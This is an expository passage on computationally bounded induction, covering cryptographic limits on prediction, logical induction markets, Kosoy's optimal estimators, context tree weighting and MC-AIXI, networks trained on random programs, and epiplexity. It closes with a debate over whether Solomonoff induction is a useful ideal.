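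The polynomial time in this result can still be enormous. For an error of ε, each block must be about (log₂ n)/ε bits long, and the method takes time exponential in that length. Ignoring constants, a million-bit record and an error of 0.1 require blocks of about 200 bits and about 2^200 steps.

Prediction would stay hard even for quantum computers if a weaker form of cryptography remains secure against them. Hiroka and colleagues study one-way puzzles, in which a fast quantum program generates a puzzle together with an answer, but no fast quantum program can find an answer from the puzzle alone. Their learner sees only measurement results from a quantum source and has to predict the next one. With close to the minimum amount of data, this task is hard on average if and only if such puzzles exist, again at infinitely many sizes.

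Goldberg and colleagues point out that secure cryptography rules out even a general-purpose learner that does only slightly better than guessing on average when fast programs draw both the rule and the examples. They see no conflict with the success of machine learning, because practical systems aren't known to learn every rule that a small circuit can compute. The hardness results show that no fast predictor can succeed on all fast sources, but they don't establish how many natural sources are hard.

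### Predicting labels without predicting the data

A learner can sometimes predict labels for data that it can't extrapolate. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees a series of items and predicts a yes-or-no label for each. An unknown polynomial-time process generates the items, and each may depend on the earlier ones in any way. A fixed rule from a known class determines the labels.

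For example, the items might be numbers from a pseudorandom generator, each labelled by whether it is above an unknown cut-off. The learner can't predict the next number, but once it appears, the learner can often deduce its label from the earlier ones.

Voitovych and colleagues prove that if a class of rules has a finite VC dimension, one algorithm makes a vanishing fraction of mistakes under every process that runs within a given polynomial time limit. The VC dimension is the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible combination, and for cut-offs it is 1. The algorithm runs random programs to produce many imaginary series of items, and uses these to judge which differences between rules are likely to matter. Drawing complete series is easy, and the algorithm never has to draw series that continue the actual observations, which is hard if one-way functions exist.

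The fraction of mistakes may fall very slowly. Let KL be the expected regret, in bits, of the random-program simulator relative to the true process. If the algorithm draws T² imaginary series for T real observations, the main term in the bound on the fraction of mistakes is about KL/log₂ T, ignoring constants. When KL is 100 bits, this term falls below 1 only after about 2^100 observations. Voitovych and colleagues show that the trade-off between the simulator's quality and the number of series is essentially unavoidable for methods that can draw only complete series.

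### The search for a frugal universal prior

Vanessa Kosoy, a learning theorist, has looked for what she calls a frugal universal prior, which is roughly a prior broad enough to serve as a general simplicity prior but usable for learning without too much computation. The obvious candidate is a bounded Solomonoff prior, which includes only programs that run within a time limit.

Kosoy long believed that this candidate must fail because Bayesian inference with it is NP-hard. One of her reasons was that exact inference would distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from coin flips, which no polynomial-time program can do. This argument shows that the inference is hard if pseudorandom generators exist, but not that it is NP-hard.

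She later noticed that finding a generator's seed resembles guessing a password. If an agent gets a reward only for entering a secret 100-bit password, unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the agent can only try one password after another. Any guarantee for such an agent must therefore allow a loss that grows exponentially with the length of the password. Like the password, the seed is random information with no structure to exploit, but the data already determine the seed, so the predictor lacks computation rather than observations.

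Kosoy conjectures that a fast learner could have a useful regret bound under a bounded Solomonoff prior if the bound includes a penalty exponential in the length of the seed. A 10-bit seed would add a factor of about a thousand, which would be tolerable. A 100-bit seed would add a factor of about 10^30, so the bound would be too weak to be useful in practice and wouldn't contradict the security of the generator.

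Stating such a bound requires separating the structured part of a hypothesis from its random part. In the theory without time limits, the length of the structured part is called sophistication. A generator with a fixed seed would have low sophistication, because its program is short and the seed counts as random information. Nobody has yet worked out the time-bounded version that Kosoy's conjecture needs.

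A generator with an unknown random seed needs different treatment because its program doesn't contain the seed. Kosoy measures the time needed to predict the sequence from past observations rather than generate it. By that measure the generator is no longer a fast hypothesis, so the bound needn't cover it.

Her main evidence is the connection between one-way functions and K^t. If K^t is easy to compute on average whenever pseudorandom generators don't exist, then pseudorandomness may be the only real obstacle to bounded induction. She acknowledges that this evidence is much weaker because the result is only average-case. Hirahara and Nanashima's results support this caveat, since their learner needs a worst-case assumption to work for every fast program.

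Kosoy's more recent work is on frugal compositional languages. A project on the funding site Manifund plans to build on it to look for a measure of simplicity more informative than Kolmogorov complexity, which is incomputable and doesn't properly rank similar hypotheses. The project description reports no results, and the regret bound remains a conjecture.

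## Bounded induction that does not run every hypothesis

Most of the predictors described so far have to run a hypothesis before it can affect a prediction. But people often have a reasonable opinion about what a program will print without running it. For example, most people would say there is about a one-half chance that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even, although the digit is fixed and a computer could work it out.

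*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes uncertainty about a digit one hasn't yet calculated from ordinary uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know how a coin landed has to look at it, but someone who doesn't know the digit can calculate it. Standard probability theory covers only uncertainty like that about the coin. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, any statement implies a mathematical truth, so if the digit is even, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure that the digit is even as that 1 + 1 = 2. The Bayesian mixture has the same problem, because its formula requires each hypothesis's exact probabilities and doesn't allow a guess about what a slow hypothesis would predict.

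### Three levels of difficulty

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has asked what the right bounded version of Solomonoff induction would be when the environment is a known program that takes too long to run. The program, E, takes a whole number n and outputs one bit. The predictor receives E and n and gives a probability that E(n) is 1. It succeeds if its probabilities are about as accurate as those of any program that takes at most A(n) steps to predict E(n), where A is a fast-growing function. The predictor may take about A(n)² steps, because it has to simulate many such programs.

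Garrabrant distinguishes three levels of difficulty:

1. E(n) takes at most A(n+1) steps. This is too long for the predictor, because A(n+1) is much larger than A(n)².
2. E(n) always finishes, but it may take any amount of time.
3. E(n) may never finish. Only the questions that E eventually answers count towards the score.

Suppose that A(1) is 8 and each later value is the cube of the one before. A(2) is 512, A(3) is about 134 million, and A(4) is about 2.4 × 10^24. The predictor has about 1.8 × 10^16 steps for question 3. At level 1, that may be too few to compute E(3), which can take up to 2.4 × 10^24 steps, but E(1) and E(2) need at most 512 and 134 million steps. The predictor can therefore compute all the earlier answers and look for patterns in them, much as in ordinary sequence prediction. Garrabrant considers this level almost completely solved.

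At level 2, the predictor may reach question 1,000 before it learns the answer to question 1. It provably cannot have one of the most valuable properties available to a predictor at level 1. Level 3 includes mathematics, since E could search for a proof or disproof of the nth mathematical statement. E would run forever on any statement that can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms.

### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

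Logical induction deals with the third kind of problem but defines success differently. Its setting is an imaginary stock market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. The predictor publishes new prices every day and must buy or sell any number of shares at those prices. A slow but reliable process also adds to a list of proven theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

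A trader is a polynomial-time program that decides how many shares to buy or sell on day n. Many of its shares may be in statements not yet settled, so Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world labels every statement true or false, consistently with the theorems listed so far and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no trader can exploit.

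Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a proof appears on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day has risked $49.50 by then. From that day on, its shares are worth $1 each in every plausible world, so it gains 50 cents a day forever and exploits the market.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two statements is true, but can't prove either one. If shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10. A trader that could keep buying at these prices would exploit the market.

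This criterion weakens an older test of rational belief, which requires that no bookmaker can offer a reasoner a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the reasoner a loss. A bookmaker can beat anyone who is unaware of a logical fact that the bookmaker knows, so passing the usual form of the test requires knowing all of logic, which no real reasoner does. A logical inductor only has to withstand bookmakers that work in polynomial time.

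### Setting the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices. Their construction works as follows:

1. List all the traders. Nobody can tell in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, so each entry pairs a program with a polynomial time limit. If the program misses its limit, it makes no trade that day.
2. Let trader k join on day k, so that only n traders are active on day n.
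3. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down a copy's trades whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world.
4. Combine the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^−(k+b).
5. Choose prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whichever statements are true.

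The combined trader can gain at most $1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. It can lose at most $2, because the weighted budgets add up to 2. If some trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too. The combined trader holds a fixed share of that copy and loses at most $2 on the others, so its own gains would also grow without limit. But its gains can't exceed $1, so no trader exploits the market.

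Step 5 seems circular, because the trades depend on the prices and the prices depend on the trades. An example is the statement "This statement costs less than 50 cents today". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and a trader should buy it. If the price is 50 cents or more, the statement is false and a trader should sell it. No price can stop a trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents from making a profit.

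Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. If a trader buys at 49 cents and sells at 51, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. To set many prices at once, they use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that any continuous rule for adjusting prices between $0 and $1 leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. Their rule raises the price of each statement the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of each one it would sell. At prices this rule leaves unchanged, the combined trader buys only statements priced at $1 and sells only those priced at $0, so it can't make a profit. The program searches for prices that closely approximate these.

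### The parity of a distant digit

Suppose the market must price a new statement every day, each of the form "the nth digit of π is even." The digits are so far out that nobody can compute them until long afterwards. For simplicity, there are only two traders. The first acts as if 90% of the digits were even, and at a price of p dollars it buys 0.9 − p shares. The second acts as if half of them were even and buys 0.5 − p shares. A negative number means the trader sells.

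The copies of the first trader have a total weight of 1/2, and those of the second have 1/4. The combined trader therefore buys

1/2 × (0.9 − p) + 1/4 × (0.5 − p)

shares, which is zero when p is about 0.767. At 76.7 cents, the weighted orders cancel. The price is a weighted average of the traders' two estimates, much like the prediction of a Bayesian mixture.

If half the digits turn out to be even, the first trader pays 76.7 cents for shares worth 50 cents on average. It buys 0.133 shares each time and loses about 3.6 cents per digit, so its copy with a $1 budget runs out of money after roughly 30 digits. Without that copy, the price falls to 70 cents. It falls to 63 cents when the $2 copy runs out, to 58 cents when the $3 copy does, and continues towards 50 cents.

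Slow answers delay this process. Until somebody computes a digit, the first trader could lose the full 10 cents it paid for its shares. The $1 copy can therefore hold only about ten open bets before it has to wait.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, with all polynomial-time traders in the market, the prices of new statements approach 50 cents if the digits are pseudorandom. This roughly means that no fast method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a group of digits in which the share of even ones differs from one half. If a fast test could pick out digits that are even 90% of the time, a trader could use it, and the prices of those statements would move towards 90 cents. The prices of "even" and "odd" must also add up to about $1 before anyone knows the digit. If they were 60 and 55 cents, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.15 and owe only $1.

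Delayed answers can make sensible probabilities look bad. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every statement in a group depends on the same distant digit. A probability of 50% is reasonable for each statement. But if the fourth digit is even, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 statements are true, and if the fifth is odd, at least 10,000 of the first 11,111 are false. The share of true statements may keep swinging forever. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices have no lasting bias on any selection of statements for which a fast program can work out each answer before the next prediction is due. This condition is much like the feedback a predictor gets at Garrabrant's first level.

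### What happens to a slow hypothesis

Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers every input at once. For any particular input n, running the program proves the statement that it prints 0, 1 or 2 on n. A logical inductor's price for the nth statement on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the run will take millions of years. If the price kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, and repeat this forever without risking more than its first dollar. The statement about all inputs has no proof, so its price stays below $1 by some margin.

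A slow hypothesis can therefore have an effect before anyone can run it. A predictor that keeps such a hypothesis without running it could, in principle, use market prices in place of its output. If H is the slow program and x is the record so far, the price of "H prints x followed by a 1" divided by the price of "H prints x" estimates the probability that H predicts a 1. This estimate can use only the patterns that fast traders find. If H's next bit looks random to all of them, the ratio will be near one half and H will contribute almost nothing to the prediction.

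The market also gives a positive probability to every statement that the axioms can't disprove. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on such a statement when its price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents when it falls below 25, and so on, buying at least one share each time. If the price went to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for $1, and those shares would pay out in the plausible worlds where the statement is true. The price must therefore stay above some positive level.

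Garrabrant and colleagues show that this level is at least a constant times 2^−κ, where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the statement. The bound resembles a simplicity prior, although the criterion refers only to traders and their profits. They also prove that the limiting prices dominate the Solomonoff prior, M. This is consistent with Putnam's diagonal argument, because a program can compute each day's prices but not their limits.

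The predictor has to run the traders to set its prices, but it doesn't have to run the slow programs they bet on. Its effective width is now the range of trading strategies its prices must withstand. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter time limit for traders, such as n² steps, would give a faster but less capable inductor.

Even so, the range of strategies grows slowly. If the list of traders starts with the shortest programs, about a million of them come before the first 20-bit program, so a 20-bit trader joins only after about a million days. Doubling the number of days adds only about one bit to the maximum program length. The order of the list also acts as a prior, because the trader at position k has a weight of 2^−k. Trader number one million would have a weight of about 2^−1,000,000. The proof would also work with weights that fall much more slowly, provided the weighted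 budgets still have a finite sum.

### The lack of a deadline

The construction limits how much each trader can gain. Since the combined trader gains at most $1 and the other copies lose at most $2 in total, a copy's gain multiplied by its weight can't exceed $3. The copy of the tenth trader with a $1 budget has a weight of 2^−11, so it can gain at most $6,144. If it makes 10 cents a day from the same pricing mistake, the mistake could last more than 60,000 days. If it instead doubled its money with each bet, it would reach the limit within 13 bets, but it might have to wait a very long time for each bet to pay out.

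No program can compute in general how long the prices take to become accurate. Suppose a program could compute, for each provable statement and each margin, a day after which the price always stays within that margin of $1. We could then determine whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day past one of these deadlines on which the price was still too low. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement ends up below $1 by some margin. But no program can decide provability for axioms strong enough to describe computation, so no program can compute the deadlines.

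The criterion also allows prices to be bad on any finite number of days, so it alone guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor.

Their algorithm is also extremely slow. It searches for prices by brute force, and 30 statements priced in whole cents allow about 10^60 combinations. Checking the budgets can mean going through every way of labelling those statements true or false, about a billion in all. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that the algorithm doesn't decide which statements are worth thinking about.

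### Optimal estimators

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, also assigns probabilities to questions that are too hard to answer in time, but without a market. Her opening example is a bet on whether a car's licence plate number, 7614829, is prime. About one number in 16 of that size is prime. It is easy to check that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to a little over one in five. (The number is in fact 271 × 28,099.)

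Anyone can settle this bet in a known amount of time. It is much less clear what a probability means for a statement such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", since nobody knows how long it would take to settle, or whether a proof exists. Instead of pricing every statement in a formal language, Kosoy considers a family of questions and a probability distribution over the questions of each size. A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

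average squared error of P ≤ average squared error of Q + ε,

where ε quickly becomes negligible as the questions get larger. P therefore competes with other fast estimators on random questions of the same size, whereas a logical inductor has to withstand traders whose profits add up over time.

In the earlier example of a one-way permutation f, the task is to estimate whether the chosen positions in a random seed s contain an odd number of 1s, given only f(s). Always answering 1/2 gives a squared error of 0.25. An estimator that could pick the right answer 60% of the time could reduce the error to 0.24, but no fast estimator can maintain such an advantage as s gets longer, so always answering 1/2 is optimal.

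Kosoy shows that, under certain conditions, optimal estimators behave like ordinary probabilities. For example, when such an estimator gives a probability of about 30%, the answer is yes about 30% of the time. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ very little on average, so a distribution over questions nearly determines how confident a polynomial-time reasoner should be.

But some problems have no optimal estimator, such as finding the parity of distant digits of π, if no fast program can compute it. On each digit, either the estimator that always answers 1 (for even) or the one that always answers 0 (for odd) has zero error. There is only one question of each size, so an optimal estimator would have to nearly match the better of the two on every large question, which would require computing the parity. A logical inductor can settle on 50 cents because a trader that always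 bets on "even" loses on some digits what it gains on others.

One way to get an optimal estimator for such problems is to allow advice, meaning extra bits that may depend on the size of the question but not on the question itself. Kosoy proves that with advice of logarithmic length, every problem of this kind has an optimal estimator under a somewhat weaker definition of a small error. The advice contains the best short program for the time available. For example, 20 bits are enough to specify any one of about a million programs.

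Finding that program may take a huge amount of computation or be impossible for any program. Kosoy suggests thinking of these estimators as fast to use but slow to prepare. Allowing more advice also raises the standard, because the estimator has to do as well as every other estimator with that much advice.

### Sampling in place of advice

An estimator can do without advice if a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. This is often possible even when the questions are hard to answer. In the example with the one-way permutation, whoever draws s can count its 1s directly and then compute f(s). For problems like this, Kosoy gives an estimator that learns from practice questions:

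1. Choose a maximum program length of l bits and generate l⁴ questions with answers.
2. Run every program of at most l bits on these questions, within a time limit.
3. Select the program with the smallest total squared error and run it on the real question.

For l = 20, that means 160,000 questions and about 2 million programs, or about 3.4 × 10^11 runs. The total time is still polynomial because l grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. The estimator is optimal even against competing estimators that receive advice of logarithmic length.

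Kosoy's *Bounded Solomonoff induction using optimal predictor schemes* applies the same method to sequence prediction. Here the question is the record so far, and the answer is the next bit. The predictor runs random programs to generate practice sequences, tests short prediction programs on them, and applies the one with the lowest average error to the real record. It only has to predict about as well as other fast predictors, so it doesn't have to find the program that generated the real data, which may be infeasible if the data are pseudorandom.

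The method is meant to cover environments whose bits each take quasi-polynomial time to compute. Such a running time may grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30 steps when n is 1,000.

The predictor is optimal on average over the random programs. The post describes the step from this to optimality in one particular environment as likely to be a theorem, but doesn't prove it. Even if the step holds, the guarantee may be weak for an environment with a long program, for the same reason that Li and Teng give for mixtures approximated only on average. A 20-bit program generates only about one in a million of the practice sequences, so the average excess error could be as low as 10^−8 even if the excess on that program's output were 0.01. For a 50-bit program, ruling out an excess of 0.01 would require an average excess below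 about 10^−17.

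## Model classes narrow enough to compute or train

Kosoy's estimator still has to run every program up to its length limit. A predictor can avoid this work if its hypotheses are similar enough to share calculations. Context tree weighting, which Willems and colleagues published in 1995, does this for hypotheses whose predictions depend only on the last few bits.

### One calculation for many trees

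A suffix tree sorts histories into groups by their most recent bits. The simplest tree puts all histories in one group. A larger tree separates histories that end in 0 from those that end in 1, and can divide either group again by the preceding bit. Each final group, called a leaf, has its own probability that the next bit is a 1. The depth D is the largest number of recent bits a tree may use.

If a group's histories have so far been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones, the next bit is a 1 with probability (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1), which is Laplace's rule with halves in place of ones. Multiplying these probabilities gives the group's own estimate for all the bits that have followed its histories.

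The prior is a simplicity prior. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes a code for trees, with a 1 for each group the tree splits and a 0 for each group it leaves whole. Groups at the maximum depth D need no bit, since no tree can split them. A tree with a code of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, and the weights sum to exactly 1.

To mix over all the trees, the method calculates a value W for every possible group. At depth D, W is the group's own estimate. For every other group,

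W = 1/2 × (the group's own estimate) + 1/2 × (W of one subgroup) × (W of the other).

One half corresponds to leaving the group whole and the other to splitting it. For the group of all histories, W is the probability that the full mixture assigns to the record.

At depth 1 there are only two trees, each with weight 1/2. Suppose the predictor sets aside a first bit of 0 as context and then observes 1, 0, 1, 0.

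| Group | Bits that followed | Group's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All histories | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3/128 |
| Histories ending in 0 | 1, 1 | 3/8 |
| Histories ending in 1 | 0, 0 | 3/8 |

The mixture's probability is 1/2 × 3/128 + 1/2 × 3/8 × 3/8 = 21/256, a loss of 3.61 bits. The larger tree now has 6/7 of the weight and predicts that the next bit will be a 1 with probability 5/6. The smaller tree has the other 1/7 and predicts a 1 with probability 1/2. The mixture therefore predicts a 1 with probability 11/14, or about 79%.

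A tree of depth at most D is either a single group or a pair of trees of depth at most D − 1, so the number of trees for each maximum depth is the square of the previous number, plus one. There is one tree of depth 0, and there are 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 trees for maximum depths 1 to 5.

The method avoids going through these trees one by one by using the rule that (a + b)(c + d) equals ac + ad + bc + bd, which replaces four multiplications with one. A new bit changes the counts only in the D + 1 groups that contain the current history. At depth 5, six updates are therefore enough for all 458,330 trees, and at depth 10, eleven updates cover about 2^602. The main resource the method uses is memory, because each observed bit can add as many as D + 1 groups that the predictor has to store.

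Doubling the computation therefore adds one bit to the effective width when the programs are unrelated and each needs its own run, but this rule does not hold for models that share calculations.

### What the trees leave out

The usual regret bound applies to this mixture. A tree with L leaves has a code of at most 2L − 1 bits. Learning the leaves' probabilities from n observations adds at most (1/2) log₂(n/L) + 1 bits per leaf, if n is at least L. For a tree with eight leaves and a million observations, the two bounds add up to about 91 bits.

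But the 2^602 trees are less varied than you might expect from their number, because none of them can use anything that happened more than ten bits ago. If a sequence repeats 99 zeros followed by a 1, the last ten bits are nearly always zeros, so a tree of depth 10 can't predict when the next 1 will come. No fixed depth is enough to track whether the number of 1s since the start is odd or even, although a tiny program can do this.

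Some patterns fit within the depth limit but take a lot of data to learn. Suppose that the next bit is a 1 with probability 90% if the last ten bits contain an odd number of 1s, and with probability 10% otherwise. A program of perhaps 100 bits could state this rule. A suffix tree needs 1,024 leaves for it, because changing any of the ten bits changes the prediction. The method has to learn each leaf's probability separately, and its regret bound doesn't guarantee an advantage over always predicting 1/2 until the record has about 6,400 bits. For a mixture that includes the 100-bit program, about 190 bits would be enough.

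### An agent built from suffix trees

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, used context tree weighting to build what they called the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier. They made two replacements:

1. A mixture over suffix trees takes the place of the mixture over all programs. The agent's own actions count as part of the history, but the trees don't have to predict them.
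2. Random sampling takes the place of the search through all possible futures. The agent simulates one future at a time, spends more simulations on actions that have done well so far, and picks the action with the best average reward when time runs out.

The abstract reports "encouraging results" in several environments that were random, unknown to the agent at the start and only partly observable.

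*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* refines the method by giving each bit of an observation its own mixture of trees. It also proves that the agent's predictions converge to the right ones if each observation depends, in a fixed way, only on a limited number of recent steps, and the trees are deep enough to cover those steps. The total squared error then grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. To act well in the long run, the agent also needs an environment in which no mistake is permanent.

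If the agent picks up a key and reaches the locked door a thousand steps later, its trees can't connect the two events unless its recent observations still show that it has the key. AIXI's mixture, by contrast, would include a program that keeps track of the key.

### Choosing one model instead of mixing

The minimum description length principle, which Rissanen proposed in 1978, selects a single model instead of averaging over many. It picks the model H with the smallest total of

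(bits needed to describe H) + (log loss of H on the data).

In the depth-1 example, the tree with one group has a total of 1 + 5.42 = 6.42 bits and the tree with two groups has 1 + 2.83 = 3.83 bits, so the principle selects the second tree. The mixture's loss is slightly lower, at 3.61 bits, because the mixture adds the probabilities from both trees.

Choosing one model saves computation afterwards, since the predictor only has to run that model, but the predictor must first find it. This is easy with suffix trees, because replacing the addition in the formula for W with a maximum gives the best tree. For unrelated programs, the search takes as much work as before.

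### Training networks on random programs

Neural networks offer another way to avoid adding up programs one by one. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable values, which a training procedure changes in small steps to reduce the loss on examples. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on the outputs of random programs:

1. Generate a random program and run it for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells.
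2. Have the network predict the program's output one symbol at a time, for up to 256 symbols.
3. Adjust the network to reduce its log loss, and repeat with new programs.

A predictor's average log loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs among the programs' outputs, which are the probabilities a Bayesian mixture over the programs would give. A perfectly trained network would therefore predict like the mixture without running any of the programs. Most of the computation happens in training, before the data to be predicted arrive.

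Training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million in total. A program with a weight of 2^−40 had about a 1 in 17,000 chance of appearing even once. If a network predicts such a program's output well, it must be using patterns it learned from more common programs.

Grau-Moya and colleagues first trained five kinds of network on data generated from random suffix trees, for which context tree weighting is the optimal predictor. The largest Transformer, a type of network also used in language models, matched the optimal predictor on sequences of the training length. The largest LSTM, an older design that updates a fixed-size memory after each symbol, came close. On sequences four times as long, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

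For random programs, the networks can't be compared with the optimal predictor, M, because M is incomputable. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on the ideal loss. They took the program that had generated each sequence, removed instructions that obviously had no effect, and used the prior probability of what remained. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, even though they never saw the programs. But the limit is loose, as Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge, so a network could beat it and still be much worse than M. The shortened program may be far from the shortest, and M also adds the weights of all other programs with the same output.

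Some of what the networks learned also transferred to other data. Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and LSTMs improved most on data from suffix trees.

None of this shows that the networks approach M. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that a network would converge to M as the limits on the programs rise, but the proof assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent the answer and a training procedure that finds it. They call the last two assumptions unrealistic and say that they can't guarantee universality. With the limits they used, the target was a computable mixture, so by Putnam's argument even a perfect copy would fail on some computable sequence.

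*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that low log loss is a weak test of Solomonoff-style induction. A better test would use sequences that look statistically alike but need programs of different complexity, such as the binary digits of π and a series of coin tosses. A predictor that has learned only statistical regularities would do equally badly on both, whereas M would learn to predict π.

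### What a small training error can hide

Training only gets close to the best possible loss, and a proof by Li and Teng shows that a predictor with a good average loss can still make large errors on unlikely hypotheses. For example, the beginning of a deterministic sequence might have a probability of only 2^−20 under the mixture. If the next N predictions after that beginning are replaced with 1/2, the average loss rises by at most N × 2^−20 bits, because hardly any training sequence starts this way. If training leaves an error of 0.01 bits, N can be more than 10,000. The predictor's average loss is then still close to the best possible, but if this sequence occurs, the predictor does no better than guessing for 10,000 bits in a row.

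In general, Li and Teng bound the extra error on a hypothesis of weight w by a constant times η/w, where η is the excess average loss left after training. If a hypothesis of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, halving η extends the same guarantee to hypotheses one bit longer. The guarantee for a trained predictor thus extends to longer hypotheses about as slowly as a search through unrelated programs does, although here the limit is training accuracy.

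If the hypotheses that occur are drawn from the prior used in training, the result is much better: the average extra error is at most a constant times η. Li and Teng also cover cases in between, where no hypothesis is more than C times as likely in use as it was in training. The bound is then proportional to log C + Cη, which is about 20 for η = 0.01 and C = 1,000, ignoring constants. So if someone expects a rare kind of sequence to matter, it helps to include more of it in the training data.

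### How much structure a bounded observer can find

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, adapt minimum description length to limited computation. They consider programs that can, within a given number of steps, both calculate the probability of any record and draw random records with those probabilities. Among these, they choose the program that minimizes the sum of its length and its expected log loss on the data. Its length is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with that much computation can use. Its expected log loss is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

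Pseudorandom data show why the two measures are useful. Without a time limit, the million bits generated from a 100-bit seed in the earlier example contain only 100 bits of randomness. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for any polynomial-time observer, the output of a secure generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, and the best model such an observer can use treats each bit as a fair coin flip.

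One experiment used cellular automata with a single row of cells, where each cell's next value depends on its own value and its two neighbours'. Networks were trained to predict the row that results from applying a rule 48 times to a random row of 64 cells. Epiplexity was then estimated from the training process. Roughly, a network absorbs a lot of structure if its loss keeps falling for a long time.

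| Rule | Loss during training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | falls quickly, then levels off | low | low |
| 30 | hardly falls | low | high |
| 54 | falls slowly for a long time | high | medium |

The programs for the three rules are almost the same length and take the same number of steps to run. So a source's length and running time don't determine how much a bounded predictor can learn from it.

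When Finzi and colleagues varied the computation available for rule 54, the best model changed unexpectedly. With little computation, the best network predicted the final row directly. They think this network had to learn about the patterns that move through the row and what happens when those patterns collide, which takes a long description. Above a certain amount of computation, a network that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because this network could simply apply the rule over and over.

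The shortest hypothesis may take too long to run, and the best one within the computing budget may be much longer. A prior whose weights fall steeply with length then gives little weight to the approximations that a bounded predictor needs. Finzi and colleagues expect sudden drops in the length of the best usable hypothesis, as the budget grows, to be unusual in natural data, where more computation normally reveals more structure.

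Their measurements depend on the networks and training methods they tried, since nobody can search all programs. The theory also guarantees less than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least logarithmically with the data's length. Ignoring constants, that lower bound is only about 20 bits for a million bits of data.

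### Is Solomonoff induction a useful ideal?

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Solomonoff's theory solves the problem of formalising optimal induction, and they discuss its value as a gold standard for practical methods. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes Solomonoff induction as the ideal predictor, equates it with the best possible compression, and tries to approximate that compression with a neural network. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples could be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction.

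Sterkenburg separates the descriptive claim that machine learning is moving towards Solomonoff's ideal from the normative claim that researchers should try to move towards it. He considers the descriptive claim empty, because any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine. To the normative claim, he replies that the theory doesn't determine which machine researchers should choose or which approximation will work better in the near future, and computable approximations need not even agree in the long run, as Neth showed.

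In his view, advice to prefer simple hypotheses doesn't fill this gap. Taking −log₂ of any predictor's probabilities turns them into code lengths, so every predictor gives higher probability to whatever is simple by its own measure. The advice has content only if it comes with a reason to use one measure instead of another.

Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who gave neural networks random parameter values and recorded which functions they computed. The networks produced functions that a common compression method could describe briefly far more often than other functions. Mingard and colleagues propose that this bias helps explain why trained networks do well on new data, and point out a similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the bias interesting, but he doubts that calling it a stand-in for a universal prior explains anything. He would instead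 ask which kinds of data the bias suits.

Context tree weighting supports his position. It works because someone chose a class of models that can be mixed with little computation, and anyone can check whether that class suits the data. Training on random programs is a better case for the ideal, since the method for generating the data came from Solomonoff's definition. But much of the practical gain came from a choice that the theory leaves open. Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the probabilities with which they generated programs and got 137 times as many interesting ones. They prove that such changes preserve universality, but the proof applies whether or not a change helps.

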